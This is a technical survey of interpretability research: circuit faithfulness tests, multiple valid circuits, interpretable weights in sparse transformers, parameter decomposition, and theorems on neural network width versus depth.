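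Gao and colleagues also defend mean ablation by arguing that putting a model in an unusual state should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for a circuit proposed in advance. But a mask search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that work, so it can find the rare cases in which the unusual state helps.

Cancellation is one way this could happen. Suppose three nodes outside a circuit add 4, −3 and −1 to the score of the right answer. Removing all three leaves the score unchanged, so they appear not to matter. In response to Drori, a researcher who had seen similar problems in another kind of circuit proposed removing random subsets of the outside nodes instead of all of them at once. Removing only the first node would lower the score by 4, showing that the score depends on it.

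A stricter version searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage. Without limits, this search could exploit random noise on particular inputs, and even a faithful circuit could fail the test. The search therefore has to choose one subset for a whole batch of examples.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation as well as a choice of nodes. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines their answers, and node C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works roughly as follows:

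1. Replace A's value with its value on another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4). If A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, this should make no difference.
2. Replace B's value in the same way, using an input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's value with its value on any random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

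The full method also applies these replacements to the inputs of each node, back to the start of the network. If performance falls, the explanation has left out something that matters. The explanation could still be wrong if performance doesn't fall, because the test checks which inputs are interchangeable at each node, not exactly what the node's values mean.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, because nodes that should be interchangeable are interchangeable on only some tasks. They think full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing. Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict. An explanation can fail, for example, because it leaves out noise that nobody wants to explain.

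Drori doesn't have a better measure yet either. One candidate ranked nodes by how much removing each one hurt performance on the task, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no obvious meaning. They may only have kept the model's activity in its normal range, as a constant bias would, so a low score might not mean the circuit had missed anything interesting.

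Drori blames the pruning method for these failures, not weight-sparse training. Sparse models may still have simpler mechanisms than dense ones, but the evidence is mostly that their circuits are smaller, and the same pruning method produced those circuits. Drori therefore suggests designing a more faithful pruning method and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models.

### Is there only one right circuit?

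Several different circuits might pass even a good test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits, penalising the reuse of edges from a circuit they had already found. On the task with Mary and John, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for random sets of the same sizes. Removing either circuit left the rest of the network performing close to chance, so each seemed necessary as well as sufficient. On eight other tests of grammar and code, pairs of accurate circuits had an intersection over union of only 5 to 11 per cent.

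The circuits found in 20 searches on the names task seem to share a common core, with many optional additions. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7 per cent. Each circuit contained only about 3 per cent of the network's edges, so 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have had no edge in common. Chen and colleagues interpret the results differently, concluding that no single mechanism is responsible for the behaviour.

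Chen and colleagues reply that the core isn't essential. When they banned the three edges, the search could no longer find good circuits for the whole task, but it still found them for sets of prompts that all named Mary first or all named John first. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if Mary always comes first and is always the right answer, a circuit can succeed by outputting the first name, without detecting that John appears twice.

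The three-edge circuit may itself be a shortcut. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of one attention head, then to the output. As in Drori's pronoun circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so its attention can't depend on what the sentence says. John appears twice and Mary once, so a head that lowered a name's score each time the name appeared would lower John's more and favour Mary. The circuit could then be right most of the time without tracking each name's role in the sentence.

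How much circuits vary also depends on the search objective. Chen and colleagues repeated Bhaskar and colleagues' edge-masking method on the names task with two objectives. When they rewarded only the right name, the least similar pair of circuits had an intersection over union of 6.4 per cent. When they rewarded matching all of the full model's output probabilities, this rose to 34 per cent. They think the second objective makes the circuits look more consistent by keeping edges that have little to do with the task. Another possibility is that this objective rules out circuits the model doesn't use.

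The replacement values had a similar effect in a method that removes edges one at a time. Changing the order in which it considered attention heads changed the circuit. When removed edges took values from altered prompts, 29 per cent of the edges that appeared in any run appeared in every run, compared with only 4 per cent when removed edges were set to zero. Zhang found that even two identical searches on an image transformer gave different results for about 3 per cent of nodes, or roughly 2,200 of 74,160, because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same way.

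Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, came close to doing so in tiny networks. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to do this with simple logic:

$$\text{XOR}(a,b) = (a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) = (a \land \lnot b) \lor (\lnot a \land b)$$

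A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for each case where exactly one input is true. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign logical operations to its units that fit the units' activity. Many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a few connections, but the different assignments give different accounts of what the units compute.

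They also started from an algorithm instead of a circuit, looking for groups of units that could represent its steps. They then swapped in those units' values from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. This test is stricter because it intervenes inside the network. Even so, with just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

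Wider networks had many more possible explanations. Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found a median of 38 explanations when the hidden layers had two units and 910,000 when they had five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks suggest. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

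Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't show which explanation is right, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest either adding stricter causal requirements or accepting more than one explanation and judging each by how well it helps people predict and control the model. The bracket-counting circuit did well by that standard because it predicted mistakes that the full model went on to make. Drori's wrong circuits for the names task would do badly because they would fail on prompts with two men's names.

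## Can single weights be given a meaning?

A circuit describes how a network does one task, so it can't show what its weights do in other contexts. In the quotation task of Gao and colleagues, every prompt calls for a closing quotation mark, and the model only has to choose the right one. But one weight in that circuit matters in the middle of strings, where it makes the model less likely to close the string too early. The task's prompts are unlikely to reveal this.

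In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined weights one at a time across ordinary text. They tested two weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues' Python model and Drori's model of simple stories. They compared these with Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture as the sparse stories model, and with Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on general text.

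### Removing one weight at a time

For each weight, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero, and run the original and altered models on a large sample of text.
2. Measure how much the predicted probabilities change at each position, and keep the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change.
3. Show these positions to a language model, which writes a rule for when the weight matters. The rule is a short Python function that can check the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.
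4. Collect 100 such rules, and discard any that apply nowhere or at more than half of all positions.
5. Score the remaining rules, then test the best one on new text.

The score compares four versions of the model. Let L be the normal loss, L_off the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_rule the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, and L_rest the loss with it restored only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

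$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rest}} - L}{L_{\text{off}} - L}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75, which requires a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010, and the proposed rule is that the weight matters when the current token is a digit. Restoring the weight only at digits lowers the loss to 2.3001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8 and the rule passes. (Recovery and inverse don't have to add up to 1, because attention can carry a weight's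 effect from one position to later ones.) A rule that picked half of all positions at random would have a recovery and an inverse of about 0.5, so it would fail.

Some real weights do much better than this. One weight in the Python model matters when the current word is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of zero. The score can depend heavily on what the rules can express. For the weight from the quotation circuit, the best score was −0.98 when a rule could check only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when a rule could also check the previous eight tokens.

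### How many weights pass?

By the strictest count, 15.0 per cent of the nonzero weights in the Python model have a rule that works, compared with 9.6 per cent in the sparse story model, 1.5 per cent in the matching dense model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m.

The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent. The ICML conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. The conference figures come from testing each rule on a single new sample of text, and the abstract's range also seems to be a more lenient count. The strict count also requires a score to be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. This requirement matters most for dense models, because many of their rules had passed by luck. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored the weights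 on ten separate samples, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation between weights in the sparse models was consistent from sample to sample, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia.

Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 percentage points, so their exact values shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules and at every pass mark, so the finding that sparse weights are easier to describe looks solid.

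Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short rule that passes the strict test. Some may have a clear role, such as responding to people's names, that a check on nearby tokens can't capture. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that if zero weights count as trivially explained, the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. But adding more zeros always raises that share.

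A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so we can know that a weight matters at the word "import" without knowing how it affects the prediction there. Examining several weights together can reveal a little more. One unit in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise the unit's activity on words such as "said" and "whispered", while three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed". The unit therefore seems to separate speaking from thinking, a distinction missing from the label "speech-verb detector". But some of the 20 rules would not pass on their own, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

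Dense weights may score low because few of them have large effects, and weights with larger effects were more likely to have a rule. If a dense network spreads one simple operation over 600 weights, each weight's effect could be lost in noise even though the operation has a short description. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that dense networks compute in a hopelessly messy way, since single weights might be the wrong parts to look at.

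### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of a network that are easier to interpret than single weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed writing all of a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network uses only a few of them on any one input. A component can involve many weights, and several components can share one weight. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons across several layers, there should be one component for that fact, and removing it should not change how the network handles text that doesn't use the fact.

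The usual building block is a rank-one matrix, which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. The difficulty is that even a very simple matrix splits into such pieces in many ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

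The second split is better if the network's inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the first is better if they lie along the axes. For example, the input (3, 3) needs both pieces of the first split but only one piece of the second, because the other piece multiplies it by zero. The weights alone can't show which split is better, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features*, so the method has to take account of the inputs the network receives.

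Braun and colleagues therefore set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and spans few layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate each component's importance, kept the k most important, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It needed a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only if researchers chose k well.

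Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these full-sized components with rank-one pieces and dropped k. A small extra network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. Training then multiplies each piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, and the output should stay the same regardless. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the output close to the original. Ordinary learned masks keep one set of parts for a whole task, whereas these importances change with every input.

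The method works very well on a toy network where the right answer is known. The network represents five features in two dimensions, as in the superposition experiments of Elhage and colleagues. When one feature is present, the network uses only that feature's column of the weight matrix, so the five columns are the natural components. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 components. Training shrank 15 of them almost to zero, and the other five matched the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 (the same direction) and an average length 0.993 times the original. The earlier method also found the right directions, but its components were about 11 per cent too short.

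Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights also limits how finely the method can split a network. In the earlier superposition example, two values represent three features on a clock face. A matrix that passes those values on unchanged can't be split into one piece per feature, because the three pieces would add up to 1.5 times the matrix. The matrix has to count as a single operation on two dimensions, however many features there are. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted such a matrix into the five-feature network, their method found two pieces that the network almost always used together.

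### Does the method find the pieces or create them?

Another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, gives more reason for concern. Both methods split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. For the weights coming out, the first method again found 100 parts, while the second found 50 pieces that acted together as one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second answer is correct and blame the first on a poor choice of k. But they had not known beforehand which answer to expect, and their own method also splits the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function if the penalty on importance is too high. That setting reproduces the network's output less accurately, which is a sensible reason to reject it, but it isn't an independent check because accuracy is also part of what the method optimises.

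In the worst case, a decomposition could satisfy most of the requirements without explaining how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output on its own text. One more component holds the remainder, so that all the components add up to the original weights. Every text then needs just one component, but the result is a giant lookup table.

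But switching on other texts' components would ruin the output, so random masks can catch this kind of cheating. The 2026 method also searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, much like the adversarial tests of circuits, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, each position in a text needed 205.

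Some good evidence suggests that these pieces reflect the model. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed, from half to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a long list of simpler units, used nearly all the units they were given. If most of the pieces were artifacts of the decomposition, we would expect the number in use to rise with the number allowed.

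Some pieces also reveal operations that studying heads or weights separately would miss. One pair of pieces, in the query and key weights of the second layer, works across several heads to make the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Editing a single piece by hand also changed the model's predictions of emoticons.

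The decomposition is far from complete. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. The search can also still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, reached 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. As with circuits, even a good decomposition could fail against an unlimited search, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to the search is enough.

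The method may also have trouble with the parts of a model that people most want to understand. In a discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the work, a commenter worried that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, whereas a circuit for something like deception might be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that the method had found the pieces for attending to recent tokens even though they are active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

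Even a perfect list of pieces would not show how they combine. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(a + b) and another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, both weights matter in either unit. But the first unit outputs the sum of its inputs, while the second outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the weights a model uses is only a proxy for a short description of its computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

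Other methods relax some of these requirements to work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations and train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

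| Model | Pieces tied to activations | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

The new pieces are clearly easier to label. But Cao, Pruinelli and Thai left out the training objectives meant to make pieces independently removable, after finding that these objectives had mixed or negative effects on their scores. The network may not use an easily labeled piece as a separate part, so the two methods have partly different aims.

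*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) returns to weight sparsity by rewriting the matrices of existing dense models, including one with 27 billion parameters, as units that each read from and write to only a few places. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large catch-all component. This saves computation and makes larger models more practical to study, but it again leaves open what the same weights do on all other text.

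## What can a wider or deeper network compute that a smaller one cannot?

Researchers who prune, mask or decompose a network treat its size mainly as an obstacle to interpreting it, but size also limits which functions the network can express. A network small enough to interpret may therefore be unable to do the task at all. Mathematicians have worked out how severe this limit is for certain functions, though few of those functions resemble the tasks people train networks to do.

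### One hidden layer is enough if it is wide enough

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where σ is the nonlinear function inside each unit. According to the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function f of d inputs between 0 and 1, and any error ε above zero, some choice of m and the weights keeps F within ε of f everywhere. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, survey the results of this kind. Cybenko proved the theorem in 1989 for S-shaped σ, and in 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that it holds for a continuous σ exactly when σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding up cubic units, for example, only ever gives another cubic.

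The theorem is easy to see with one input. If the slope of f is never steeper than C, and each unit is a step that switches from 0 to 1 at some point, then a staircase of C/ε steps stays within ε of f. For a slope of 10 and an error of 0.01, that means 1,000 units. With d inputs, a similar construction with two hidden layers divides the input space into cells of side δ and needs roughly (1/δ)ᵈ units, which is ten billion for ten inputs and cells of side 0.1.

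Some functions need far fewer units. In 1993 Barron proved that one hidden layer can achieve

$$\text{average squared error} \le \frac{4r^2B^2}{m}$$

where every input lies within a distance r of the origin. To find B, break f into waves and add up the size of each wave times its frequency. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, although B may grow with it.

The universal approximation theorem itself gives no limit on m. It also doesn't tell us whether training would find the right weights.

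### How narrow can a deep network be?

Extra depth can make up for narrow layers, but only down to a minimum width. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that ReLU networks with d inputs and one output can approximate any continuous function if each hidden layer has d + 1 units and there are enough layers. With only d units per layer, there are continuous functions that the network can't closely approximate, however deep it is. For example, a network with two inputs and two units per layer can't closely approximate a function shaped like a single round hill in the middle of a square.

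Their construction may need very many layers, on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of inputs and δ is how close two inputs must be for f to change by at most ε. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that if only the average error matters, the minimum width for several outputs is the larger of d + 1 and the number of outputs. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) places the minimum between d + 1 and d plus the number of outputs for several variants of ReLU.

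These limits depend on each layer receiving input only from the layer before it. Hanin and Sellke point out that if connections can skip layers, one unit per layer is enough. A network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can be rearranged so that each unit becomes its own layer, connected directly to the input and the output. The new network has 1,000 layers and computes the same function, but each path from input to output still passes through only one hidden unit, so the number of layers can be a misleading measure of depth. Transformers also have skip connections, since every layer adds to the residual stream.

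For smooth functions, width and depth are largely interchangeable. Mukherjee and Talukdar restate a 2021 theorem by Kohler and Langer in which two differently shaped networks reach the same accuracy. One has about Mᵈ units per layer and a depth that grows with the logarithm of M, while the other has about Mᵈ layers of a fixed width. A larger M gives a smaller error. The total number of units is similar in both, so we need a different kind of function to find a clear advantage for depth.

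### The tent map

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a function that oscillates rapidly. It starts from the tent map, which two ReLU units can compute:

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T repeatedly to 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.4.

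Applying T twice produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents. After k applications, the graph has 2ᵏ straight pieces, each spanning the full height from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ. Ten applications give 1,024 pieces and 512 peaks.

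A deep network can do this with two units per layer. The units compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(t − 1/2), where t is the value so far, and the next layer's weights combine them into 2ReLU(t) − 4ReLU(t − 1/2). Ten layers therefore need 20 hidden units.

A network with one hidden layer needs far more units. With a single input, each ReLU unit's output is a line with one bend, so a weighted sum of m units has at most m bends and m + 1 pieces. The function has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units, and 1,024 are enough, with one to set the initial slope and one for each bend.

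Networks of intermediate depth can compute several applications of T in each layer. T applied five times has 32 pieces, which 32 units can compute in one layer, so two such layers compute all ten applications. The table gives the size of each network built this way, not counting biases.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,088 |
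| 5 | 4 | 20 | 72 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Most of the saving in units comes from adding the second layer, and going from five layers to ten saves none. These savings don't show whether the deep or the shallow version is easier to interpret.

### Why depth multiplies pieces

Telgarsky's general argument compares adding functions with composing them. Suppose f has p straight pieces and g has q. Their sum can bend only where f or g bends, so it has at most p + q pieces. But in f(g(x)), each of g's q pieces can sweep across all p pieces of f, so there can be as many as pq. It follows that with one input, L layers of m ReLU units can produce at most

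$$(2m)^L$$

pieces. Width is in the base and depth is in the exponent.

The argument so far covers only exact computation, but Telgarsky also ruled out a shallow network coming close with fewer pieces. At the 1,024 points starting at 0 and going up in steps of 1/1,024, ten applications of T give 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Suppose we use a network with one hidden layer of 127 units to reproduce this pattern, and count an output of at least 1/2 as a 1.

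1. The network's function has at most 128 straight pieces, and each piece crosses the level 1/2 at most once. This divides the points into at most 256 groups, each with the same answer throughout.
2. Groups of one or two points can hold at most 512 points in total, so at least 512 points are in larger groups.
3. The correct answers alternate, so at least a third of the points in any larger group are wrong.

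The network therefore gets at least a sixth of the points wrong, while the deep network with 20 units gets them all right.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned this into a more general theorem. For every whole number k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs d, there is a function f that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, such that

$$\int_{[0,1]^d} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx \ge \frac{1}{64}$$

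for every ReLU network g with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem rules out shallower ones only up to 1,024, so it doesn't yet prove that depth saves anything. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and more than a million units in 20 layers are not enough.

The function behind the theorem is essentially T applied k³ + 4 times, or 8,004 times at k = 20, so its slope is 2^8,004. No ordinary computer could usefully evaluate it by running the network, because each application of T uses up one binary digit of x. If x is stored to 53 binary places, 54 applications turn every starting value into exactly zero.

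*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network by a certain norm, which grows with the size of the weights, instead of by its number of units. The tent map T needs a slope of 2 at every layer to keep folding. If we multiply T by a number below 1/2, its output never reaches the fold at 1/2, so applying it again only shrinks the first tent.

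Telgarsky also found that functions like this are rare, so depth lets a small network compute some special functions but not most functions. If we assign random labels to enough points, a network with any fixed arrangement of units will probably get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. The number of points needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the square of the number of layers.

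### When does one more layer help?

Telgarsky compared very deep networks with much shallower ones. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a large difference between networks with one and two hidden layers, which they call two-layer and three-layer networks because they count the output. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they constructed a function and a probability distribution over inputs with these properties:

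- A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a width of order d^(19/4).
- Every network with one hidden layer and a width of at most ce^(cd) has an average squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive constant.

The function depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer can approximate the square of each input. The sum of these squares approximates the squared distance, which the second layer can turn into the required output.

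In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output changes along only one direction and is constant perpendicular to it. The network's function can therefore be broken into waves that run along only these directions, one for each unit. Eldan and Shamir chose a function that contains rapid waves in every direction. To cover all of them, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the dimension.

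Unlike Telgarsky's function, this one is not exponentially steep. The choice of inputs still matters, though. Eldan and Shamir's distribution occasionally produces inputs very far from the origin. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over a cube, Hsu and colleagues have shown that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function whose slope stays below a fixed limit, to any fixed accuracy. (Polynomial means growing like some fixed power of d, such as d⁴.)

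For about ten years, nobody could prove a similar exponential gap between two fixed depths once the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, did so in August 2026, for every pair of neighbouring depths. Depth here means the number of hidden layers plus one. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for every d ≥ 2 and k ≥ 2, some function f of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1, and some distribution over inputs satisfy two conditions:

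1. A ReLU network of depth k + 1 and width at most Cd⁴ computes f exactly.
2. Every ReLU network N of depth k whose width is at most

$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)} \quad \text{has} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[(N(x) - f(x))^2\big] \ge \frac{1}{24}$$

With 100 inputs and k = 3, the shallower network fails at any width up to about 3 × 10²⁷, while the deeper one needs at most 10⁸ times C. With 20 inputs, the limit for the shallower network is only about 13,000, below d⁴ = 160,000, so the theorem doesn't establish a gap unless C is small. An error of 1/24 is large for this function because always guessing 1/2 gives an error of 1/12, and the shallower network can remove at most half of that.

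The proof starts with a single tent and uses each new layer to make 2ᵈ small copies of the previous function, one near each corner of a d-dimensional cube. A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer bends only along a flat surface. If the copies were exactly at the corners, one flat surface could cut half of them. Safran moves them slightly so that no flat surface can cut more than d copies.

A first layer of width w then cuts at most wd copies. On all the others, every first-layer unit is either fully on or fully off. The layer is therefore linear there and can merge with the next one, which leaves a shallower network facing the previous, simpler function. Repeating this argument k − 1 times gives an error of at least

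$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{wd}{2^d}\right)^{k-1}$$

which is at least 1/24 at the width in the theorem.

The copies have to be exponentially small. Safran enlarges them to keep the slope of f at or below 1, but this moves every input to a distance of order 2 to the power (k − 1)d³ from the origin. Rescaling the inputs to reduce that distance would make the slope equally extreme.

Removing this extreme scale would be difficult. Vardi and Shamir showed that, for well-behaved functions and inputs, proving an exponential gap between a fixed depth of at least 4 and some larger fixed depth would also settle long-open questions about threshold circuits, which are networks whose units output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

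Safran has one result at a more ordinary scale. On the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, a depth-4 network of polynomial width can compute a certain function with a slope of at most 2√d, but a depth-3 network needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in its first hidden layer to match that function exactly. This lower bound applies only to exact matches, so a much smaller depth-3 network might still come very close.

### Binary inputs and exact answers

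In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) obtained a trade-off for inputs that are each 0 or 1. Their function multiplies square roots of prime numbers, and each input determines whether one prime is included. With three inputs and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30.

A network with n + 1 layers of constant width can keep a running product and use one input at each layer. Any ReLU network of depth D and width w that computes the function exactly must satisfy

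$$w^D = \Omega(2^n)$$

which means that wᴰ is at least some constant times 2ⁿ. Ignoring the constant, 100 inputs require a width of about 1,000 at depth 10 and about a million at depth 5.

The proof works by counting paths. A ReLU network's output is a sum over open paths, including any that start from a bias. When the inputs are 0 or 1, each path adds either the product of its weights or nothing, so all 2ⁿ outputs are sums of numbers from one fixed list, with one number per path. No output of this function is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, so the list must contain at least 2ⁿ numbers, but a network of this width and depth has only about wᴰ paths.

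This argument depends on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel note that threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can compute any polynomial number of the answer's binary digits by adding logarithms and then exponentiating the sum. For practical purposes, then, the function doesn't need a deep network. They also prove that showing a similar gap for networks with yes-or-no answers and limited precision would give new lower bounds for threshold circuits, so Safran's difficulty arises here too.

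Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that deep networks do well on vision and language because those problems have a hierarchical structure. That is plausible, but these theorems don't establish it, because they concern functions designed to be hard for shallow networks.

### Depth in transformers

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding, from a list of links between points, whether a route exists from one point to another. It is closer to something we might want a language model to do, because following a long chain of logical steps has the same form.

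Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve this for n points if its depth grows with the logarithm of n. The method doubles the length of the routes it knows about in each round. Let Bᵣ(i, j) be true if there is a route from i to j with at most 2ʳ links. Then

$$B_{r+1}(i,j) = \text{true if } B_r(i,k) \text{ and } B_r(k,j) \text{ are both true for some } k$$

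On a chain of nine points, the transformer first identifies single links, then routes of two links, then four, then all eight. Each round takes two layers, and the construction needs 18 more, so a graph with n points takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers in total. For 128 points, that is 32 layers, as many as some small language models have.

The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of i, j and k. For 128 points, that is about 2.1 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but this would take roughly 10²⁸ blank tokens, more than anyone could supply.

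Adding width instead would probably not work. If depth stays fixed and width grows only polynomially with the input length, then, under a mild condition on how the weights are produced, the transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Connectivity in graphs with one-way links is among the hardest problems in NL, the class that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. If TC⁰ does not contain NL, as is assumed here, a fixed-depth transformer would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve this problem. For two-way links, the corresponding assumption is that TC⁰ does not contain L, the same class as NL but without guessing.

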